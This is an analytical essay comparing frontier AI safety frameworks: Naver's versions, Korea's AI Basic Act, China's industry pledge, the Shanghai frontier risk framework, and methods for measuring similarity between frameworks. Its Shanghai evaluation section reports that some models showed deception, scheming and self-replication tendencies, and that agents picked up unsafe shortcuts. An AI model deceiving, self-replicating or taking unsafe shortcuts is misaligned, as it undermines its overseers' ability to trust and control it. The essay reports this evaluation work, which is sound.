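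Naver runs a search engine and builds the HyperCLOVA X language models. It published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing at Seoul. Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in Korea. The outside partners Naver names are Korean universities, not METR or SaferAI.

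### Naver's framework, step by step

Naver (2024) addresses two risks, with a separate tool for each. The first is loss of control, in which AI causes "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for catastrophic purposes, mainly illustrated by biochemical weapons.

Naver sorts AI into three classes when addressing loss of control. "Hyperscale" systems have no evaluation cycle. "Frontier" systems are the most capable that exist or will arrive in the next few years, and Naver aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. It will set rules for "future" AI later. Naver does not specify a test for loss of control, what result would be alarming, or how it would respond to such a result.

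It is also unclear whether this timetable covered Naver's own models. In a blog post that August, Naver described HyperCLOVA X as both a frontier model and a hyperscale one. Under the timetable, a frontier model would be tested every quarter, while a hyperscale model would have no scheduled test.

For misuse, Naver uses a decision matrix:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
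| General-purpose system | Release it and monitor it | Withhold it until further safeguards are in place |
| Special-purpose system | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

If a general chatbot gave useful instructions for making a nerve agent, Naver would have to withhold it until added safeguards had proved effective. If a system built for biochemical work posed the same danger, Naver would not release it at all. These consequences are firmer than "may consider". But Naver does not define a low or high need for safeguards, so whoever makes that judgement effectively decides the outcome. A working group chooses which issues go to the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

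Naver also adapted its framework to Korea. It applies three Korean datasets on sensitive questions and social bias (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ) to its models. In April 2024 it held a public challenge in which participants tried to make language models produce harmful content in seven areas, including disinformation and cyberattacks. It plans to help other countries build "sovereign AI" suited to their languages and cultures, with benchmarks for the risks specific to each.

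This work is sensible because a bias test written for Americans will miss many Korean prejudices, and it suits a company that wants to sell AI abroad. But the three datasets do not measure whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control. Naver localised its treatment of everyday harms but left the catastrophic risks it had adopted from abroad largely unchanged.

### What Naver borrowed

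The table compares Naver's text with the three frameworks that came before it, in their original versions.

| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Naver | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between tests | DeepMind: 6x effective compute and 3 months of fine-tuning. Anthropic: 4x and 3 months. OpenAI: 2x | 6x performance or 3 months | Borrowed and altered |
| Risk domains | Several, including cyberattacks | Loss of control and misuse | Simplified |
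| Capability thresholds | In all three | None | Dropped |
| Security of model weights | In all three | None | Dropped |
| Conditions for stopping | Release and, to varying degrees, development | Release only | Simplified |
| Sorting systems by purpose | None | Decision matrix | New |
| Datasets for local culture | None | Korean datasets | New |

The testing interval is the best evidence that Naver copied from DeepMind. Of the three earlier developers, only DeepMind combined a sixfold interval with a three-month one, and it had published its framework one month before Naver did. METR's comparison of frameworks came out in August, too late to be Naver's source. Naver almost certainly took the numbers from DeepMind's text, either directly or through someone who had read it.

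DeepMind had already turned Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer into an interval between tests, and Naver changed it again by applying it to performance. Taken literally, Naver's version does not work, because a model that already answers 20% of a test's questions correctly cannot improve its score sixfold. Naver does suggest using training compute as an indicator, which brings the rule closer to DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues point out that DeepMind later replaced its fixed interval with a promise of "regular" evaluations.

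The two risk categories have a less specific origin. Misuse and loss of control were both topics at the Bletchley summit, which Naver attended. Naver's phrase about the disempowerment of the human species had appeared in surveys of AI researchers since 2022.

### Why it scored 10%

Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 7% for identifying risks, 7% for analysing them, 8% for treating them and 18% for governance, which comes to 10% overall because the four parts count equally. Naver lost marks because it had no measurable signs of risk, gave no reasons for choosing its two risk categories, and did not work out how either harm might come about. It mentioned only a few safeguards and did not connect them to particular risks.

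The reviewers did praise the clear testing schedule, the fairly well-defined release decisions and the board's role. Naver scored higher on governance than Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, finds five of its nine elements in Naver's framework, which is the only one without measures to protect model weights from theft.

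A company behind the frontier needs some way of noticing when elaborate safeguards become necessary, even if it may not need them yet. METR published its template for such companies too late for Naver to use in June 2024, but Naver could have added something similar in a revision.

### The 2026 version

Naver published a new version in July 2026 that took a different approach. Naver (2026) explains that its services now combine several models, including other companies' models, so safety depends on the service as well as the model. It also cites the new Korean law as a reason for the change.

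Version 2.0 has nine risk categories, one for each pairing of three groups to protect (users, the public and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). In its new matrix, the "special" row covers the fields that the law classes as high-impact, including medicine and hiring, whereas in 2024 it was for uses such as biochemical work. The strictest cell used to forbid release, but now requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver will check whether each service meets its safety standards, but does not commit to withholding one that fails.

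The new version omits loss of control and the three-month rule. If it replaces the 2024 text, Naver has dropped two of the five elements that METR credited it with, the testing interval and the conditions for withholding a release. Naver would also have moved further from its Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough. But both versions may apply. Naver now calls the 2024 text a "Beta" but has not announced that the text is withdrawn, and has reissued it with the name of a safety centre that Naver founded only in March 2026.

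### The Business Pledge and the other companies

Of the six Korean companies that signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge, only Naver and Samsung had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Eight foreign companies signed the pledge at the same time as the six, and Cisco joined in August 2024.

The pledge was much easier to keep than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), companies promise internal policies for finding risks, using evaluation results and responding to incidents. They also promise to invest in advanced models, support small businesses and train workers. The pledge has no capability thresholds, no deadline and no duty to publish a framework or withhold a dangerous model. It recognises the Commitments, and its signatories say they will work "in line with" them, but that is a much weaker promise than signing them.

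Samsung's claim that its framework for consumer devices fulfilled the Business Pledge is fair, because the pledge committed companies to little more than internal risk management.

Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, announced its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024. According to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, the initiative covers risks caused by AI and by humans, a division close to Naver's. Kakao says the initiative has three parts: ethics principles, a risk management cycle and risk governance.

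LG AI Research built a risk taxonomy called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT). By the company's count, it has 226 categories, grouped under universal human values, social safety, Korean concerns, and emerging risks. The company's paper *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* traces the taxonomy to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Korean law and culture. KT, a telecoms company, also wrote a risk taxonomy for Korean conditions after reviewing foreign government and industry frameworks.

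These documents mostly adapt AI ethics to local conditions. A company can classify 226 risks without deciding what result would make it hold back a model.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act supports the industry with research funding, data infrastructure and training, and also regulates it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the regulation into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance for high-impact AI in sensitive fields. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, Article 32 sets out the duties for frontier models, Articles 33 to 35 set out those for high-impact AI, and a system can fall under both.

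The government set the Act's details in an enforcement decree. It published a draft on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December. Two days later it rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would keep the decree largely unchanged, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The Act, the decree and several lesser rules took effect together on 22 January 2026.

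The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold. Korean developers' models may well fall below the threshold too.

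A draft notice on safety added risk-based criteria to the computing threshold. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, operators of systems that qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, manage incidents and submit results. A typical safety framework tightens safeguards when a test finds a dangerous ability, but under the Korean rules a small model could show dangerous abilities in every biological test and still be exempt from the safety duties because its training used too little computing.

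The government has hardly begun to enforce the Act. It promised to defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in extreme cases such as loss of life or serious human rights violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. In December 2026, a month before the grace period was due to end, Korea's main employers' federation asked for an extension, arguing that important standards were still unsettled. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (김, 2026) also cites a survey, released in January 2026, in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing to comply.

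Severe risk has not been the main subject of debate since the Act took effect. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), the amendments that came into force in July concerned public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups, and companies complained about the criteria for high-impact AI.

### Where the law came from

The Korean law's structure looks similar to that of the EU's AI Act, which also separates sensitive uses of AI from the most powerful general-purpose models and uses training compute to help identify the latter. IAPP describes the Korean law as following the EU and Colorado. But Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25, and therefore covers fewer models. Korea's figure matches the one in a 2023 American executive order and California's 2025 law, so Korea seems to have combined a European structure with an American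 threshold.

The law shows little sign of having drawn directly on company frameworks. Its safety duties are ordinary risk-management steps and lack the distinctive details that link Naver's text to DeepMind's. Kim Kyeong-man, a senior official at the science ministry, said the government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

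The law and the frameworks may resemble each other because both drew on the AI summits. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* takes its examples of serious risk from "global discussions". These examples are models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Ministers at the Seoul summit had named both dangers, which are close to Naver's two categories. Companies may have more influence on later guidance. In January 2025 the institute's head said the institute would build a risk management system with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*.

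### Imitation, pressure or preparation

Imitation best explains the content of Naver's 2024 framework. Naver copied a rule that had already lost its original purpose, and the Korean version of the framework describes it as taking shape in line with global trends. Parliament passed the AI law six months later, so Naver was not responding to the law's requirements, though it may have expected some kind of regulation.

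Pressure from the host government probably helped get the signatures. South Korea's president co-hosted the summit, and the science minister announced the Business Pledge alongside the companies, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The pressure may also have hurried Naver, which published its framework almost eight months before the Paris deadline, but it did not lead either Naver or Samsung to write a demanding one.

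Preparation for the law explains the 2026 documents better. Naver built the law's high-impact category into its new matrix, and LG AI Research discusses the Act in the foreword to its *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서*, though it urges companies to do more than react passively to regulation. Naver shifted its focus away from severe risks at the same time as it adapted to the law. Its move from single models to services may have contributed more to this change than the law did, but under the Act it had little reason to keep the loss-of-control rules if its models fell below the computing threshold.

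## December 2024 to 2025: China's industry pledge and where it came from

South Korea's government could press Korean companies to sign at its own summit in Seoul. The organisers approached Chinese developers before the summit, but only Zhipu among them signed. Seven months later, on 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, which became famous a month later for its R1 model.

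### Who wrote the pledge and who signed it

The pledge came out under the name of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which New America's *Translation* (2019) describes as apparently "pseudo-official". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the group that founded the alliance in 2017. CAICT still runs the alliance's secretariat, and the same person heads both. The pledge's preamble presents the commitments as "industry self-regulation", but CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, states that the academy drafted them.

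The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists DeepSeek, oddly translated as "DeepQuest", among the signatories, along with Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. China Mobile and an arm of China Telecom also signed, as did the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign, but the pledge still covered far more of China's AI industry than the Seoul commitments, which only three Chinese companies ever signed.

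### The pledge and the Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Chinese pledge has six commitments. The table compares them with the Seoul signatories' eight main promises and with another passage of the Seoul text, in which the signatories affirm current best practices.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a responsible leader and set up a specialised team |
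| Testing | Assess models before deployment; red-team them for severe and novel threats | Red-team models before release or update; give priority to reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk would be intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards are not enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
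| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; report capabilities and limitations | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks; no deadline |
| Data | No equivalent | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt business data and control access to it |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Run regular penetration tests; prepare for incidents |
| Open-source models | No equivalent | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures |
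| Research | Study the risks of frontier AI to society | Study risks from AI agents and robots, among others |

Both texts include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but for different purposes. A Chinese signatory could keep its promise by checking whether a model gives reliable medical advice, without ever testing whether it helps anyone make a weapon. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that both sets of red-teaming promises are aimed at severe threats, but this overstates what the Chinese text commits companies to.

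The data and infrastructure clauses are more concrete than anything comparable in the Seoul text. An auditor could check whether a company encrypts its customers' files or has run a penetration test (a simulated break-in). The clause on open-source models is vaguer, but it addresses a gap, since many signatories release their models' weights.

The pledge's closest equivalent to a capability threshold is a "baseline", but companies that sign don't have to explain their baselines or withhold a model that falls short of them. Tarn Systems, the invented company with the vague framework, could have signed without changing its threshold or its rule on delays, but it would have had to do more about data security.

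Singer suggests that thresholds seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence. This is plausible, but companies may also have preferred a pledge that could never stop a release.

### The second round

CAICT soon asked signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

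On 26 July 2025, CAICT and other institutions released an expanded version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) hardly changed the first five commitments. It expanded the sixth with a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it did not define. It also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education, but still set no thresholds.

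*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader objected in the comments that no company had yet signed the new text, which was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

DeepSeek does not seem to have withdrawn from the original pledge, although it may have chosen not to endorse the expanded one. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed originally, and five joined in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. That makes 22, the number CAICT still gave in January 2026. The published version of the expanded text lists no company signatories, so it does not show whether DeepSeek endorsed it.

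### What is known about compliance

Eighteen of the 22 companies disclosed something about their practices in July 2025, according to CAICT. That was a better response than the Seoul commitments got, but the companies had less to do. CAICT's website summarised 43 practices on subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines and red-teaming. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the summaries generic and of little use for understanding what any one company did.

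The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found major gaps in the risk assessments and safety frameworks of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu. It placed xAI and Meta in the same group, so the problem was not unique to China. The index also assessed the Chinese companies against a standard that the domestic pledge did not set.

CAICT could check some of the promises itself, because it tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2025 it released safety results for fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But it anonymised most of the results, so customers could not use them to avoid the riskiest models, and companies with bad results faced little public pressure. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026, after which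 it planned to issue certificates and publish results.

### The case for a Western source

Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, since the two contain similar promises and "sometimes identical language". Singer also sees a pattern in which Chinese institutions first prepare a domestic version of an international idea, which makes it easier to join the international version later. For example, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

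The pledge's timing is consistent with a link to the international AI summits, since it appeared seven months after Seoul and seven weeks before Paris. Singer hoped it would lead more Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI did join, but neither had published a safety framework by October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

Some of the shared wording is older than the Seoul text. In July 2023, American developers promised at the White House to report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, to study risks to society, including bias and discrimination, and to use AI to help with "society's greatest challenges". The Chinese pledge ends with the same three subjects in the same order. Its research clause mentions bias and discrimination, which the corresponding Seoul passage omits, and refers to challenges faced by "society", where the Seoul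 text has "the world". The pledge's drafters probably knew the White House commitments, directly or through a text based on them.

The Seoul commitments repeated most of the White House list as existing best practice and added the framework, the thresholds and the promise to withhold a dangerous model. The Chinese drafters adopted none of these additions. CAICT's own account of the Seoul commitments also leaves out the promises to set thresholds and halt development, though it mentions that companies promised to complete specified tests before release.

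### The case for a Chinese source

The alliance had drafted a "self-discipline" pledge in May 2019. It covered risk assessment throughout a system's life, data security, transparency and supervision by society. It also called for narrowing the "intelligence gap", a phrase repeated almost exactly in the commitments of July 2025. The 2019 draft was firmer than the 2024 pledge on one point. It required that humans be able to take over a system promptly to avoid a loss of control, while the 2024 pledge only lists "uncontrollable elements" as a subject for research.

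The alliance therefore did not need a foreign summit to think of an industry pledge or to worry about losing control of AI. But the 2024 pledge added red-teaming and dedicated safety teams, which the 2019 draft did not mention. The draft's transparency clause was about making algorithms explainable, whereas the pledge's is about telling the public what a model can do. These changes resemble the American and Seoul texts, though red-teaming was common practice by then and CAICT could have adopted it from many sources.

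Chinese regulation is another possible source of the pledge. China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the 2023 rules require safety assessments mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Political content is also the main concern in some of CAICT's testing. When CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, they found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. But the pledge has no clause on political content, perhaps because the law already covered it, so the content rules explain CAICT's tests better than they explain the pledge's wording.

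The government's priorities explain more about the timing. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). A ministry-sponsored industry pledge was a natural next step. It might also have been preparation for regulation, since Singer notes that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 formed a basis for the later rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

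### Localisation, with the consequences left out

CAICT seems to have written the pledge for both domestic and international audiences. Its preamble is about seizing development opportunities, and it pairs "high-level" safety with "high-quality development", a stock phrase of Chinese officials. The 2025 version is bilingual. Its Chinese text describes self-discipline as the key to winning the trust of society, while the English text refers to the trust of the "international community".

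Localisation, the kind of selective borrowing that Acharya described in Southeast Asia, explains this mixture better than a purely Western or purely Chinese origin. The form of the pledge came from the alliance's earlier work, and several of its newer promises probably came from abroad. CAICT added security duties that suited Chinese regulation and the country's many open-source developers.

But the pledge requires companies to act on specific dangers only in ordinary security, where a company that finds a flaw in its infrastructure has to report it and respond. For catastrophic risks, it specifies neither the dangers nor what companies must do about them, so its resemblance to the Seoul commitments on these risks is mostly superficial.

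Chinese experts did not object to the idea of thresholds. In February 2025, CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. CAICT's January 2026 report advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they can accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. The report cites the second version of that framework, from 2025, but describes two features of the first version that OpenAI had already dropped, the four risk grades and the persuasion category.

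### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, at the same conference as the expanded pledge. The framework is a non-binding guideline for any developer of general-purpose models, and it is more demanding than the pledge.

The framework has two kinds of threshold for severe risks. A red line marks an outcome that would be intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model could contribute to one. Together they create three zones:

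| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as normal and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

A developer places the lines by considering where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For instance, a model that can correct mistakes in a virology experiment is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. Many Western thresholds focus only on the model's abilities.

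The borrowing is much easier to trace in a report from Shanghai AI Lab than in the pledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applies the framework to real models and cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks. It also uses Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The report's seven risk areas include persuasion (also in OpenAI's first framework), self-replication (in Anthropic's) and AI research (in Google DeepMind's). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the Shanghai work as a sign that Chinese evaluators were converging with British and American ones on risks and methods.

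The red and yellow lines also have domestic origins. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed them in Shanghai in July 2024 as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability. According to Concordia AI, its chief executive had called for international red lines at the Seoul summit two months earlier. The framework kept the consequences that CAICT's pledge left out, probably because a research laboratory could recommend a halt without committing any company to one.

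### What the evaluations found

None of the eighteen models covered in the July 2025 report crossed a red line. Eight were Chinese, and the rest were from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
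| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | Tested, but not assigned a zone |

Under the framework, these results meant that most of the models needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment because of their persuasiveness alone. But thirteen of the eighteen were open models, whose developers cannot control who uses them. Newer models also tended to have worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

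The biological result resembles the one that led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. The Shanghai researchers instead called for deeper assessment before drawing conclusions. They were also testing other organisations' models, so they could not impose safeguards.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) evaluated thirteen newer models, including ones from Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax. The models quickly solved easy and moderately hard hacking exercises, but failed those that needed long planning and rarely recovered from their own errors. These results cover models available by January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

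Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. In the deception tests, a model became dishonest in unrelated areas when as few as 1–5% of its training examples were flawed. AI agents that built their own memories and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

The researchers also tested defences, including a training method that made models' opinions shift up to 62% less under manipulation without making the models less capable. The update covered five of the original seven areas. It left out collusion and, more surprisingly, biological and chemical weapons, where confidence in the models' safety had been lowest in the first report.

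## Measuring whether the published texts agree, 2024 to 2026

The Shanghai framework and China's industry pledge both resemble Western documents, but only the Shanghai framework includes an instruction for developers to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. Whether frameworks have become more alike therefore depends on whether one compares their topics, their vocabulary, their commitments or the practices of the companies that wrote them. Researchers have measured the topics and commitments fairly well, but know much less about the practices.

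### Topics

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the best guide to which topics the frameworks cover. Its December 2025 edition checks twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
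| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The 12 frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (82%), and six contain all nine. This is a lot of agreement, but METR took its list from the first three frameworks, so the count favours them and gives later frameworks no credit for topics the first three lacked.

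The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve mention biological or chemical weapons, but only six explicitly cover AI that automates AI research. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, while Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination as well as weapons. METR also notes that xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores much more than most developers do.

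A count of topics cannot show how firmly a company has committed to them. METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but the passage it quotes describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

### Vocabulary

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and in how they carry out each step.

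The standards define "risk". The medical device standard, for example, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Frameworks mostly leave the definition implicit, and their thresholds describe what a model can do, not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Aviation has a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The frameworks have no comparable limit, so readers cannot tell whether a company's biological and cyber thresholds represent the same amount of risk, or whether two companies' biological thresholds do.

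The same word can mean different things in different frameworks. Suppose a model makes it much easier for someone with little training to build a known biological weapon. By the definitions that METR quotes, Microsoft would rate it "critical", its highest grade. OpenAI would probably rate it "high", because it reserves "critical" for models that help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or that carry out the whole process without human help. The grade matters because OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse during development only for "critical" models.

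OpenAI and Meta offer a clearer case of shared wording. Meta considers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's criteria are almost the same, with "severe" in place of "catastrophic" and "measurable" added. Meta published its framework in February 2025 and OpenAI published its second version that April, so OpenAI may have borrowed from Meta, or both may have used another source. The companies still chose different risks. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement and Meta does not, and Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the risks it leaves out fail its criteria.

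The Oxford comparison also found that some frameworks have features that general risk standards rarely include. Some use quick early tests to decide when a deeper evaluation is necessary, and some provide for outside testing of models. The comparison is not independent of SaferAI, because three of its authors work there.

### How software would compare the texts

Software can measure similarity without anyone reading the frameworks. The simplest method turns each text into a list of word counts and calculates how closely the lists match. The result, called cosine similarity, runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Three invented promises show the problem:

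- A: "We will pause development if the safeguards are not ready."
- B: "We may pause development if the safeguards are not ready."
- C: "Training stops until protections work."

When no word repeats within a sentence, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. A and B have ten words each and share nine, so they score 0.9. A and C share none, so they score 0, even though they require nearly the same thing and B requires nothing.

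A common refinement gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. In its basic form, the weight is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. With twelve frameworks, a word found in only two gets a weight of log(12/2), or about 1.8, and a word found in all twelve gets log(12/12), which is zero. This removes some boilerplate, but "will" and "may" probably appear in every framework, so they would also get a weight of zero, and A and B would score a perfect 1.

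Newer methods use a language model to convert each passage into numbers that reflect its meaning. They would probably classify A and C as related, but they can also treat passages that share a subject as if they shared a position. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applied all these techniques together to 91 model policies and tested the results against 883 documents in a larger collection. It found that language about cybersecurity spanned two of its categories, safety and national security.

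Another option is to have a language model compare the texts. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, did this at the Japan AI Safety Institute with ten policy documents, mostly from governments and international bodies. Their system sorts the contents of two documents under fifteen headings and scores the similarity under each from 0 to 5. The scores depended substantially on which of five models was used. Three human experts who scored two of the pairs largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, and two points is the difference between "partial overlap" and "slight overlap".

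None of these documents was a company's safety framework. If someone ran the same software on the frameworks, boilerplate would be a serious problem, because many companies drew on the Seoul commitments or METR's publications. Two frameworks that paraphrase the same Seoul paragraph would look alike even if everything else in them differed. An analyst would have to remove passages that match a common source before comparing the remaining promises one at a time.

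Zhu (2026) did much of the groundwork in *Silent Revision*, collecting 43 labelled versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and, for seven companies, comparing earlier versions with later ones promise by promise. Zhu counted a change if it altered what a promise covers, what triggers it, who must act, what gets disclosed, what follows, or how firm the promise is on a scale from "must" down to "recommend". A and B are far apart on this scale. Zhu used the method to follow each company's revisions, but it could also be used to compare companies. The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder, and language models did all the reliability checks.

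### How SaferAI scored the promises

The most thorough measurement of what the frameworks require is still the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues. Its 65 criteria fall into four dimensions: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), risk analysis (how it sets limits and thresholds), risk treatment (its safeguards), and governance (who decides and who checks). Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights.

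Two researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the detail and commitment increase. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and the other scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

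The table sets the results beside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Company | METR elements (of 9) | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
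| Microsoft | 9 | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

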